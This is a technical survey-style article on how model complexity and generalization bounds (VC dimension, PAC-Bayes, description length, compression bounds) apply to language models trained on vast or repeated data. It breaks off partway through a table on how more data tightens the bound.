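# What model complexity means when the training data is effectively unbounded

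## What complexity meant for a fixed dataset, and what changes when data do not run out

In machine learning, a model's complexity measures how freely it can fit data, or how long a description is needed to specify the particular model that training produced. Statisticians and computer scientists developed such measures for people who fit a model to a fixed number of examples and want to know how far to trust it on new ones. Large language models match that situation badly. Their developers have so much text that a model trains on most of it only once, and such a model does about as well on new text as on its training text. This leaves little difference for the old measures to explain, and researchers disagree about what complexity still means.

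### Training loss, population loss and the gap between them

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number for how bad its predictions are. For a language model, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) used a vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, for which uniform random guessing gives a loss of about 10.4 nats per token. Its models with 151 million parameters finished near 3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in twenty for the right token.

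The training loss is the average loss over the examples used in training. The population loss is the expected loss on an example drawn from the same source. People estimate it on held-out examples because they can't compute it exactly. The generalization gap is the population loss minus the training loss.

The gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data arises because choosing the best fit also selects for luck. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average about one of them gets all ten right, but that person's record doesn't help predict the eleventh toss. Similarly, when training searches a large set of candidate models for the one that fits best, some of the fit is real and some is luck, and the luck does not carry over to new data. With n tosses, it takes about 2ⁿ guessers to produce one perfect record by chance, so the effect of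 luck depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates relative to n.

Flexibility alone does not cause overfitting, though. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a high-order polynomial fitted to points on a straight line. Many settings of its coefficients fit every point, and many of those oscillate between the points. If a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient is added, the same polynomial settles on the line. It can still represent all the same functions, but the penalty favors some over others. Much of the later argument depends on whether "complexity" should refer to all the functions a model can represent or to the one that training picked.

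### The classical answer

Generalization bounds share a structure, as Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*: the error on new data is at most an estimate of the error plus a penalty for complexity. For a loss that lies between 0 and 1, the common form is

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity} + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples.

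The simplest version has a short proof. Fix one model h before looking at the data. By a standard inequality of Hoeffding's, the chance that its training loss falls below its population loss by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Training chooses among many models, so the guarantee has to cover all of them at once. Give each model a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and allow it a share P(h)·δ of the total permitted chance of failure. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to P(h)·δ and solving for ε gives the formula above, with log 1/P(h) in the place of complexity. The argument needs independent examples and weights chosen before the data arrive. (Successive tokens of a text are not independent, which is why PAC-Bayes work on language models needs special token-level bounds.)

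The oldest measure of complexity is the capacity of the whole class of models. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. Bounds built on it have the form above, up to constants and logarithms. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) collects results showing that, for common feedforward networks, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers. The penalty is the same whichever model in the class training finds. But neural network architectures that generalize well on real images can also perfectly fit images with random labels, so a capacity bound gives no useful guarantee for them on a training set of that size.

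In PAC-Bayes bounds, the penalty depends instead on the chosen model. The weights P(h) form a prior, and a model with a high prior weight gets a small penalty even if the model class is enormous. If training outputs a distribution Q over models, the penalty is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to Q, which measures how far training moved from the prior. Any prior fixed in advance gives a valid bound, though a poor choice makes the bound loose.

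Minimum description length (MDL) selects the model that gives the shortest total message when one transmits the model and then the data encoded with its help. The model's complexity is the length of its part of the message. A code of L bits corresponds to a prior weight of about 2^−L, so a code length can go straight into the bound. Wilson's method is to train a network, measure its training loss and the size of its compressed file, and substitute both into the bound. Other codes, such as prequential coding, transmit the training data in order instead of the compressed file. The effective dimension that Abbas and colleagues study is also derived from MDL. It counts the parameters that make a real difference to the predictions, and its definition includes the sample size n, so the same model can get a different value as data accumulate.

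Bayesian evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability a model class assigns to the training data, averaged over parameter settings drawn from the prior. A model class has low evidence if only a small fraction of its settings fit the data. For a classifier that fits its training set perfectly, complexity is the negative logarithm of the probability that parameters drawn from the prior would also fit it perfectly. This quantity also yields a PAC-Bayes bound, so the Bayesian and PAC-Bayes approaches overlap. The local learning coefficient, a more recent related measure, describes how the volume of good settings shrinks around a solution.

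### A billion nats and a growing dataset

Suppose the data grow while a model's complexity stays fixed at 10⁹ nats, equivalent to a compressed file of about 180 megabytes. With δ at 0.05, the term log 1/δ adds 3 nats, which is negligible.

| Examples (n) | Bound on the gap at 10⁹ nats | Complexity at which the bound would be 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.71 | 2 × 10⁵ nats |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.22 | 2 × 10⁶ nats |
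| 10¹¹ | 0.071 | 2 × 10⁷ nats |
| 10¹² | 0.022 | 2 × 10⁸ nats |
| 10¹³ | 0.0071 | 2 × 10⁹ nats |

The bound falls a hundredfold and the model plays no part in it. A network that has picked up grammar, arithmetic and the plots of novels gets the same figures as one whose 180 megabytes are random digits. A model that guesses uniformly has a gap of exactly zero and has learned nothing. The right-hand column puts it the other way round: with a billion examples, a guarantee of 0.01 requires a very simple model, and with ten trillion almost anything under two billion nats will do. So a small gap on a huge dataset is weak evidence about complexity. (It was never strong evidence, since the formula gives only a ceiling and a complex model can sit well below it.)

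The table holds complexity fixed while n grows by a factor of ten thousand. If complexity grew in proportion to n, the bound would not shrink.

### How researchers used to judge a measure

For neural networks, most of these bounds were vacuous, meaning they guaranteed nothing better than the loss of random guessing, so researchers turned to a weaker test. They trained many networks and checked whether a measure ranked them in the same order as their generalization gaps. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested some 40 measures this way on more than 10,000 image classifiers. It defined a complexity measure by the test itself, as a quantity that should usually be lower when the gap is smaller. Many measures based on the size of the weights instead tended to be higher when the gap was smaller. Measures of sharpness, which is how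 fast the loss rises under small changes to the parameters, did best. A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), examined 24 measures in individual experimental settings rather than on average, and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

The same line of work led to a public competition at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was meant to be larger for networks with larger gaps. All the networks had close to 100 percent training accuracy, so an entry could not win by simply returning the training loss. The VC dimension served as the weak baseline. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how much an entry revealed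 about the gap beyond what settings such as batch size and depth already revealed.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) reports the outcome of the competition, which used 550 networks in eight tasks, four of them hidden from the entrants. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning measure, which multiplied two quantities, an index of how well a network's internal representations cluster and the network's accuracy on blends of two training images from the same class. It averaged about 23 on the hidden tasks. Although the measures were meant to detect overfitting, the top entries had themselves overfitted to the development tasks. The winner's performance dropped by 41 percent on the hidden tasks and the runner-up's by 76 percent.

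Later work has not fixed the approach's problems. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained one image network with the Adam optimizer at two learning rates. The test error was nearly the same at both, but the path norm, a well-regarded measure based on weights, went from around 0.1 to above 100,000. They also found that a popular PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same values for an easy dataset and a hard one. A bound based on the marginal likelihood ranked the datasets correctly, but by construction it does not depend on how a network was trained.

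The method depends on ranking models by their gaps, so if every model in a collection has a gap near zero, there is hardly any order to predict. The competition's organizers picked architectures that often have large gaps, and the training sets ranged from 2,040 to about 73,000 images.

### Three senses of "unbounded" data

People who say that language models have unlimited data can mean at least three things, and the consequences for the gap differ.

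One change is that training uses each example once. Every batch is new when it arrives, so the loss on it, measured before the update, is a fair estimate of the population loss at that moment. The usual training curve is therefore already a test curve, but checking whether the model memorized a batch requires measuring the loss on that batch again later. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compared image networks trained for 100 passes over 50,000 images with networks trained for a single pass over 5 million. The two groups ended up with similar test error, often within 3 percent of each other across 500 randomly chosen architectures, even where reusing images had opened a large gap between training and test error.

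Xiao instead means a supply of data too rich for the model to fit, with the training loss still falling when the compute runs out. In Xiao's runs on C4, a large collection of web text, the training and test curves stayed together as model size grew 500-fold and compute 250,000-fold. This condition depends on the size of the model relative to the data, not on whether each example is used only once. A small model could go through a vast corpus twice without coming close to fitting it, while a very large model might memorize much of a modest corpus in one pass.

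A data stream may also never end, and its source may change during training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) points out that developers of frontier models increasingly train in stages and change the data mixture between them. The usual split into training and held-out examples of one task does not carry over directly, so the study had to build a substitute from what its models had and had not encountered. A changing source also makes the definitions ambiguous, because population loss is an expectation over some source. If the source in March differs from the source in June, one has to specify which of them the gap refers to.

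### Two jobs for one number

Researchers have used complexity for two purposes. One is to predict the gap, which was the aim of the bounds and the competition. The other is to describe how much structure a model has learned from the data, as opposed to noise it could never have predicted. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of animal photographs with their pixels shuffled. The shuffled images contain a lot of information in the ordinary sense, but a model can extract almost nothing from them that it could use elsewhere.

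With a small fixed dataset, it was easy to treat guaranteeing generalization and describing the model as one job, because a model that had absorbed noise also had a large gap between training and test error. The two jobs become distinct when the gap is small, and they also tolerate different errors. Overestimating complexity only loosens a guarantee, but it makes a description wrong. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) considers a network with billions of parameters that has trained on only a few examples. The network must have a short description, since anyone could rebuild it from its random starting point and those examples. Compressing its parameters overestimates the length of that description, because the compressed file still grows with the size of the network.

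There are five main views of what to do about this. The first, which follows from Xiao's argument, is that complexity no longer matters once the data exceed the model's capacity, and that effort should go into lowering the training loss. PAC-Bayes theorists reply that compressibility still gives generalization guarantees, even for very large models. On the description-length view, complexity is the number of bits a model has learned from its data, whether or not training and test loss differ. Finzi and colleagues make that number depend on the learner's computing power, and a Bayesian school identifies complexity with a volume in parameter space. Proponents of these views disagree about whether complexity levels off or keeps growing as data grow, whether it shows what a model has learned, and whether it still means anything when developers repeat data or keep training on data from a changing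 source.

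## The view that complexity no longer matters once data outrun the model

The argument for ignoring complexity is that people measured it to control overfitting, and a model that makes one pass over data far richer than itself does not overfit.

### Three parts of the test loss

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, split the expected loss on new data into three parts. For a model h with training loss L̂(h) and population loss L(h),

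$$L(h) \;=\; \underbrace{E}_{\text{irreducible error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat L(h) - E}_{\text{approximation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{L(h) - \hat L(h)}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

The irreducible error E is the loss that would remain even for someone who knew exactly what process generated the text, because text is partly unpredictable. The approximation gap is the amount by which the model's training loss exceeds E. It is large if the model is too small or the optimizer fails to find good parameters. The equation is true by algebra, so the argument depends on the sizes of the terms. Nobody can reduce E, so if the generalization gap is tiny, only the approximation gap is left to reduce.

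In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) made an early case for a tiny gap. At the time, developers commonly made dozens of passes over their data (100 for the first GPT model, 40 for BERT). Komatsuzaki trained a 45-million-parameter language model for 65,000 steps, either as ten passes over 45 million tokens or as one pass over 450 million. The one-pass run matched the ten-pass run's best loss after only 20,000 steps.

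Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, gives the formal argument. The loss on a fresh batch is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, and so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. Training therefore descends the population loss, which is the quantity people care about. This fails on a second pass, because the parameters already depend on the examples in the batch. Aitchison concludes that Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible models to avoid overconfidence, have no overfitting to correct in one-pass training.

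Under this argument, the amount of data still matters. A one-pass run on a small corpus ends early, with a high loss on both the training text and new text, so a shortage of data widens the approximation gap rather than the generalization gap.

The large-scale evidence comes from Xiao's runs, where training and test curves stayed together while models grew 500-fold and compute 250,000-fold. Xiao calls this the "skydiving" regime. In a small image classifier, by contrast, the two curves overlap at first and then separate as the model starts to fit its particular training images. Xiao's growth figures are consistent with compute-optimal training, which raises parameters and tokens in step, since compute is proportional to their product. If the data did grow about as fast as the models, the curves can't show what happens when only the models grow.

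### What regularization was for

Regularization is any technique that discourages a model from fitting noise, and it usually raises training loss. If there is no gap between training and test loss, regularization should not help. Xiao tested this by applying the same techniques in both settings.

The L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Without it, an image network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, reached 85.6 percent accuracy in training and 70.3 percent on test images. With it, the figures were 80.7 and 76.4, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 4. Xiao then trained four language models of 151 million parameters, with and without L2 and weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and under Adam-type optimizers it is not equivalent to an L2 penalty. The model with neither finished at a loss of 2.980, the one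 with only L2 at 2.975, and the one with both at 2.983. With one run of each, those differences mean little. Weight decay alone gave 2.952, which looks like a real gain. It presumably helped the optimizer, since there was no visible gap between training and test loss to close.

Two other habits from image classification did no better. One is to set the learning rate, the size of each training step, close to the largest value at which training stays stable. For Xiao's language models the best rate was far below that limit, and it remained so when the optimizer, batch size or model size changed. The other habit is to prefer small batches, whose noisy gradients supposedly lead to solutions that generalize better. Xiao tried batches from 16 to 1,024 sequences, searching for the best learning rate at each size, and found that the smallest and largest batches did worse than those in between. *Beyond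 Implicit Bias* (2023) tests the effect of the noise more directly. In its experiments, the loss curves of noisy runs quickly matched those of quieter ones once the noise levels were equalized partway through training. The paper concludes that with fresh data, small batches have only computational benefits.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has since fallen out of use too. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without it had lower language-modeling loss, handled grammar better and scored higher on question answering after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task).

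Weight decay has a benefit that pretraining loss doesn't measure. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss of the values they tried, but 0.3 gave the best average on six sets of reasoning problems after fine-tuning. They also found that more weight decay reduced overfitting on the training data, which means there was at least some overfitting. Xiao's claim still holds for pretraining loss, but it doesn't follow that a developer who cares about the finished model can drop regularization.

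### Choosing a method without a second run

If complexity and regularization no longer guide design, developers need another way to choose between designs. With small datasets, researchers trained several models and kept the one that did best on held-out data. At the largest scale, a developer may be able to afford only one run and so has to compare designs on small models. Xiao shows three cases in which the design that did best at small scale was no longer the best at large scale.

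In one case, a constant learning rate did as well as a rate that falls with the model's width, up to a width of 1,024, and then fell steadily behind. In another, a well-known recipe for carrying settings from small models to large ones lost its advantage, probably because it assumes that all models train for the same number of steps, whereas compute-optimal training uses more steps for larger models. The third case combined a different activation function, stronger weight decay and normalized gradients, which together did clearly better on small models but worse beyond 200 to 300 exaflops of training compute (an exaflop here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). Xiao could not explain this reversal.

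Extrapolating from small runs did not make the comparison reliable. In the third case, Xiao fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from compute, to five small runs of each method. The fitted curves crossed at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, more than ten times the compute at which the methods actually crossed.

Later work attributes much of the problem to poor tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 combinations. It was recognizable but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models are also harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. *Fantastic Pretraining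 Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) similarly reports, in a comparison of 11 optimizers, that fair tuning removed most of the advantage earlier papers had claimed over AdamW, the standard choice. The remaining speedup for the best alternatives shrank to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters.

This fits Xiao's first two reversals, which came from poor rules for adjusting a setting as size changes. It makes the problem look less hopeless than Xiao suggests. But Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound in extrapolation, and their largest test model had only 268 million parameters.

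### The Deep Bootstrap

So far the view covers only models with more data than they can absorb. Nakkiran and colleagues tried in 2020 to extend something like it to small datasets. They imagined two copies of a training run, identical in architecture, settings and number of steps. The real run reuses a fixed set of n examples, and the ideal run gets fresh examples at every step. After t steps,

$$\text{TestError}(f_t) = \text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{ideal}}) + \underbrace{\left[\text{TestError}(f_t) - \text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{ideal}})\right]}_{\text{bootstrap error}}$$

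This split does not include training error. The name comes from the statistical bootstrap, which redraws from a sample instead of drawing new data. If the bootstrap error is small, a network generalizes well from limited data because it would have learned quickly from unlimited data, and there is no separate gap to explain by complexity.

The main experiment compares a "real" run, which makes 100 passes over 50,000 images, with an "ideal" run, which makes one pass over 5 million. The standard benchmark, CIFAR-10, has only 60,000 small images, so the team used a generative model to make 6 million similar ones and labeled them with a classifier that was 98.5 percent accurate. They measured "soft error", which is one minus the probability the network gave to the right label. They stopped both runs when the real one reached 1 percent training error, because after that it barely changes while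 the ideal one keeps improving.

One comparison within the framework was between a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters and a fully connected one with 1.17 billion, which can represent every function the smaller network can. Both came close to zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. In the ideal runs, which had nearly the same test errors as the real ones, the convolutional network was ahead because it learned faster. The usual explanation is instead that training is biased toward simpler or better solutions in the convolutional case.

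The bootstrap error can be large. It was larger with few training images and larger without data augmentation (random crops and flips that make reused images look partly new). It can also be large when test error rises and then falls again during training. In a linear regression with 1,000 input dimensions and 20 examples, where the true relation was linear, the ideal run did far better than the real one.

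The exception that matters most for language models is the choice of metric. The test loss of the real and ideal runs diverged drastically even where their soft error stayed close, because a network trained repeatedly on the same data makes ever more confident predictions, including wrong ones. Developers judge language models by test loss, so the image results are weak evidence that reusing text is nearly as good as having more of it.

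### Why the gap should stay small

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues accept that the generalization gap is very small when models see their data once or a few times. They object to treating this as the end of the matter. As models improve, the approximation gap keeps shrinking, so a generalization gap that stayed put would eventually become the larger of the two. Nobody has observed that, which means the generalization gap must be falling at least as fast. Yet compute-optimal training keeps the number of tokens per parameter at about 20, so a penalty based on counting parameters would not fall at all. (Their own explanation uses the compressibility of large models, and yields guarantees that tighten with scale.)

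Aitchison's argument concerns a batch the model has yet to train on, so it does not settle this question. The generalization gap is the difference between the finished model's loss on new text and its loss on text it has already trained on. An unbiased gradient does not prevent a large model from memorizing a batch the first time it trains on it. Large models do little of this relative to what they learn, which depends on the models and the data, and some notion of complexity is an obvious candidate for explaining it.

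A small gap also doesn't show what a model has learned. Some evidence does favor the view here. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data are the same. But Han and colleagues found that models with similar pretraining loss can differ in how well they respond to further training. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns only what models can do before that further training.

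### When the data repeat

Xiao suggested that the old wisdom might apply again in fine-tuning, where there are fewer tokens than parameters, and in a future where compute outgrows the supply of good text. Researchers have since simulated that future by restricting models to a small corpus.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited the training data to 200 million tokens but not the number of passes over it. With ordinary weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the loss again fell steadily with size, and the best value for the largest models was 3.2, about thirty times the usual 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used 100 million tokens. For a 257-million-parameter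 model, strong weight decay, tuned together with the learning rate and number of passes, cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. That reduction is about sixteen times the one Xiao saw from weight decay in compute-optimal training, though the data and the tuning differed.

A recent scaling law states the boundary of the view in one formula. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, build on a form that Lovelace and colleagues proposed earlier the same year. For N parameters, U distinct tokens and R passes,

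$$L \;=\; L_{\text{fresh}}(N,\,UR) \;+\; c\,(R-1)^{p}\,\frac{N^{q}}{U^{s}}$$

where the first term is the loss that the usual law for abundant data predicts for N parameters and UR fresh tokens, and c, p, q and s are positive constants fitted to experiments. The last term is the cost of overfitting. With a single pass, R − 1 is zero and the term vanishes, leaving the usual law, in which a larger model is always better. With more passes it grows with the size of the model and shrinks as distinct tokens are added, much as a classical complexity penalty would.

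Baron and colleagues also fitted a rule for the best weight decay, using runs that mostly made between 2 and 64 passes. The best weight decay rises as R^0.66 and N^0.40 and falls as U^0.87. Doubling the number of passes therefore multiplies it by about 1.6, while doubling the amount of distinct text reduces it to a little over half.

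## The PAC-Bayes view that compressibility guarantees generalization

When developers make several passes over the same text, the overfitting penalty in the fitted scaling laws grows with the number of parameters. PAC-Bayes theorists think the parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity. In Wilson's version of the argument, a class of models can be arbitrarily large as long as something favors the simple ones among those that fit the data. Complexity is then the length of the shortest description of the trained model. On this view, a network with a billion parameters that someone could rebuild from a 20-megabyte file counts as a 20-megabyte model.

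Wilson, Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and their collaborators agree that a large language model's generalization gap is tiny. They want to prove that it must be, using figures computed for actual models.

### From file size to guarantee

Using a file size in the classical bound requires a code chosen before seeing the data. The code turns every possible model h into a string of L(h) bits, and no string is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the numbers 2^−L(h) then add up to at most 1 over all models, so they can serve as the prior weights P(h). With these weights, log 1/P(h) equals L(h) ln 2, the compressed size in nats.

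The proof from Hoeffding's inequality, in which each model gets a share P(h)·δ of the permitted chance of failure, then goes through as before. For m independent data points and a loss that lies in an interval of width Δ, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_{\text{pop}}(h) \;\le\; L_{\text{train}}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This holds for every model at once, so it doesn't matter how training picked the one it did.

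Ordinary file formats allow one file to be the beginning of another, but adding about 2 log₂ C bits to a code of C bits prevents this. For a file of a billion bits, that is about 60 extra bits. The file can leave out the architecture and the random starting point, because neither depends on the data and the decoder can already have both. Any choice that someone makes after seeing the data has to go into the file.

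### Documents as data points

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent data points, but successive tokens are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats each document as one data point and averages the loss over its tokens.

They also had to deal with the fact that the loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. Their remedy was prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

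$$p_{\text{smoothed}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}} + \alpha/V$$

With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,257, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits, and the smoothing raises it by at most 0.15 bits.

The harder problem was the number of documents. Finzi and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on compute-optimal models that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the compressed file has to be very small. Lotfi's group made it that small by restricting what training could change. Their method, SubLoRA, keeps the network at its random starting point and adds an update built from small matrices. A fixed random projection generates the entries of these matrices from a much shorter vector. The file contains only that vector and a few settings, such as the learning rate and α. A random seed regenerates everything else.

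For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, this gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, so the bound was not vacuous, and it was the first such bound for language-model pretraining. The same architecture trained normally and then compressed got a bound of 70.76 bits. But the SubLoRA model performed much worse than the ordinary one. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35, and much of what it wrote was ungrammatical.

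One result did favor the view. With the training data held fixed, four larger models, with 354 to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, all slightly better than the smallest model's. A penalty based on parameter count would have made the larger models' bounds worse.

### Tokens as data points

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated each token as a data point, which raised m to 9 billion on OpenWebText, the same collection of web pages. Because tokens depend on one another, the proof uses a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game in which the player may change the stakes after seeing earlier results.

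Fix a model, and let ℓᵢ be its loss on the i-th token. Let eᵢ be the average loss it would have had at that position if the source had drawn the i-th token afresh after the same preceding text. The difference eᵢ − ℓᵢ depends on what came before, but its average given what came before is zero, by the definition of eᵢ. Azuma's inequality shows that sums of such differences concentrate just as sums of independent ones do. The chance that their mean exceeds ε is at most exp(−2mε²/Δ²), where Δ is now the root mean square of the ranges at the individual tokens. The rest of the argument, with its shares of the failure probability, carries over without change:

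$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e_i \;\le\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_i + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With so many data points, Lotfi and colleagues could use much larger files and no longer had to change the training. They took the published GPT-2 small and quantized it, storing each parameter with fewer bits. This gave a bound of 7.61 bits for a model that writes decent English. They then did the same with Meta's LLaMA2 models, quantized to 2 bits per parameter and evaluated on Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

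| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

To test whether word frequencies and common word pairs alone could explain a bound of 7.6 bits, Lotfi's group computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The best of these bounds was 10.5 bits, with one token of context. With two tokens, the bound rose to 15.3 because the table of counts became too long. GPT-2's bound fell from 13.9 bits with no context to 7.6 with 1,024 tokens.

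Within each family, however, the largest model has the lowest loss but the worst guarantee. At 2 bits each, 70 billion parameters come to nearly 10¹¹ nats. Dividing by twice 1.2 trillion tokens and taking the square root gives 0.2. Multiplying by the loss range of 15 to 20 bits gives a penalty of 3 to 4 bits per token, compared with about 1 bit for the 7-billion-parameter model. The view was supposed to discard parameter count, but the guarantee still depends on it because a quantized file uses a set number of bits per parameter.

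### Using the variance instead of the worst case

Azuma's inequality allows for the largest possible surprise at every token, though most tokens are far less surprising. Finzi and colleagues replaced it with a version of Freedman's inequality, which uses the variance. The true variance depends on the unknown source of the text, so they needed a substitute that could be computed from the training data.

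Their substitute starts from a number yₖ that is available before token k arrives: the average loss the model would have if the token came from its own predictions. For a > −1, let v(a) = a − ln(1 + a), which is close to a²/2 when a is small. Choose t > 0 small enough that t(yₖ − ℓₖ) always stays above −1, and define

$$M_k = \exp\big(t(e_k-\ell_k) - v(t(y_k-\ell_k))\big) = e^{\mu}\,\big(1+t(y_k-\ell_k)\big), \qquad \mu = t(e_k-y_k)$$

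Given the preceding text, the average of ℓₖ is eₖ, so the average of Mₖ is e^μ(1 − μ), which is never more than 1. The product of the Mₖ over n tokens therefore has an expected value of at most 1, and by Ville's inequality it exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by tn gives, with probability 1 − ε,

$$\frac1n\sum_k (e_k-\ell_k) \;\le\; \frac1t\left[\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{n} + \frac1n\sum_k v\big(t(y_k-\ell_k)\big)\right]$$

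Every term on the right can be computed. A small t inflates the first term and a large t inflates the second, so they tried a grid of 1,000 values and kept the best, which adds ln 1000, about 7 nats, in the union bound. Dividing the failure probability among the models as before gives a gap of at most ΔC + Σ√C. Here C is the compressed size of the model in nats per training token, plus a negligible extra, and Σ is at most twice the root-mean-square difference between ℓₖ and yₖ. The range Δ is now multiplied by C, whereas in the Azuma bound it was multiplied by the square root of C/2. When C is 0.1, the factor is 0.1 instead of 0.22, and the relative advantage grows as C shrinks.

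Adding smoothing and quantization gives the full bound. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and b bits per parameter after quantization,

$$L_{\text{pop}}(\text{copy}) \;\le\; L_{\text{train}} + \underbrace{C\ln V}_{\text{random guess}} + \underbrace{\Sigma\sqrt{C}}_{\text{loss variation}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{2C}}_{\text{smoothing}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{train}}(\text{quantized})-L_{\text{train}}}_{\text{quantization gap}}, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

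The first term on the right is the training loss of the original model. The left side is the population loss of a quantized and smoothed copy. The random-guess term gets its name from ln V, the loss of uniform guessing in nats.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose checkpoints and training data are public. They chose checkpoints at about 20 tokens per parameter, quantized them to 4 bits per parameter and set the failure probability at 1 percent. They dropped the 12-billion-parameter model because quantization failed on it. The bound fell with model size, roughly in parallel with the training loss. The coefficient Σ also fell, and they fitted it as 0.27 + 8337·N^−0.54.

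Not counting the drop in training loss, these two declines and a similar one in the quantization gap lower the bound by only a fraction of a nat. Most of the penalty comes from the random-guess and smoothing terms, which total about 2 nats for every model because b and D/N are fixed. The evaluation thus certifies a lower population loss for larger models, mostly because their training loss is lower.

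Finzi and colleagues expect the true complexity per token to fall as well, based on the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, rounding errors in the others have little effect, and a larger model can be stored with fewer bits per parameter. The curvature they measured falls off fast enough for this, though the quantization method that the proof assumes takes too much computation to run. In an estimate from the training curves, information also grows more slowly than the parameter count, but this estimate gave looser bounds at these sizes.

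### What 50 times more data does to the bound

Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter. Then C ≈ 1/9 and ln V ≈ 11, so the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a population loss below 4, compared with about 11 for random guessing.

A model compressed to 3 bits per parameter and trained on 20 tokens per parameter takes up 0.15 bits per training token. Intuitively, a file that small can't contain much of the particular text it was trained on, so the model must lower its loss mostly by learning regularities.

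Now take the same model and train it on 1,000 tokens per parameter.

| Contribution (nats per token) | 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits | 1,000 tokens, 3 bits | 1,000 tokens, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.111 | 0.0022 | 0.0059 |
| Random guess | 1.22 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Loss variation (Σ = 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Smoothing | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
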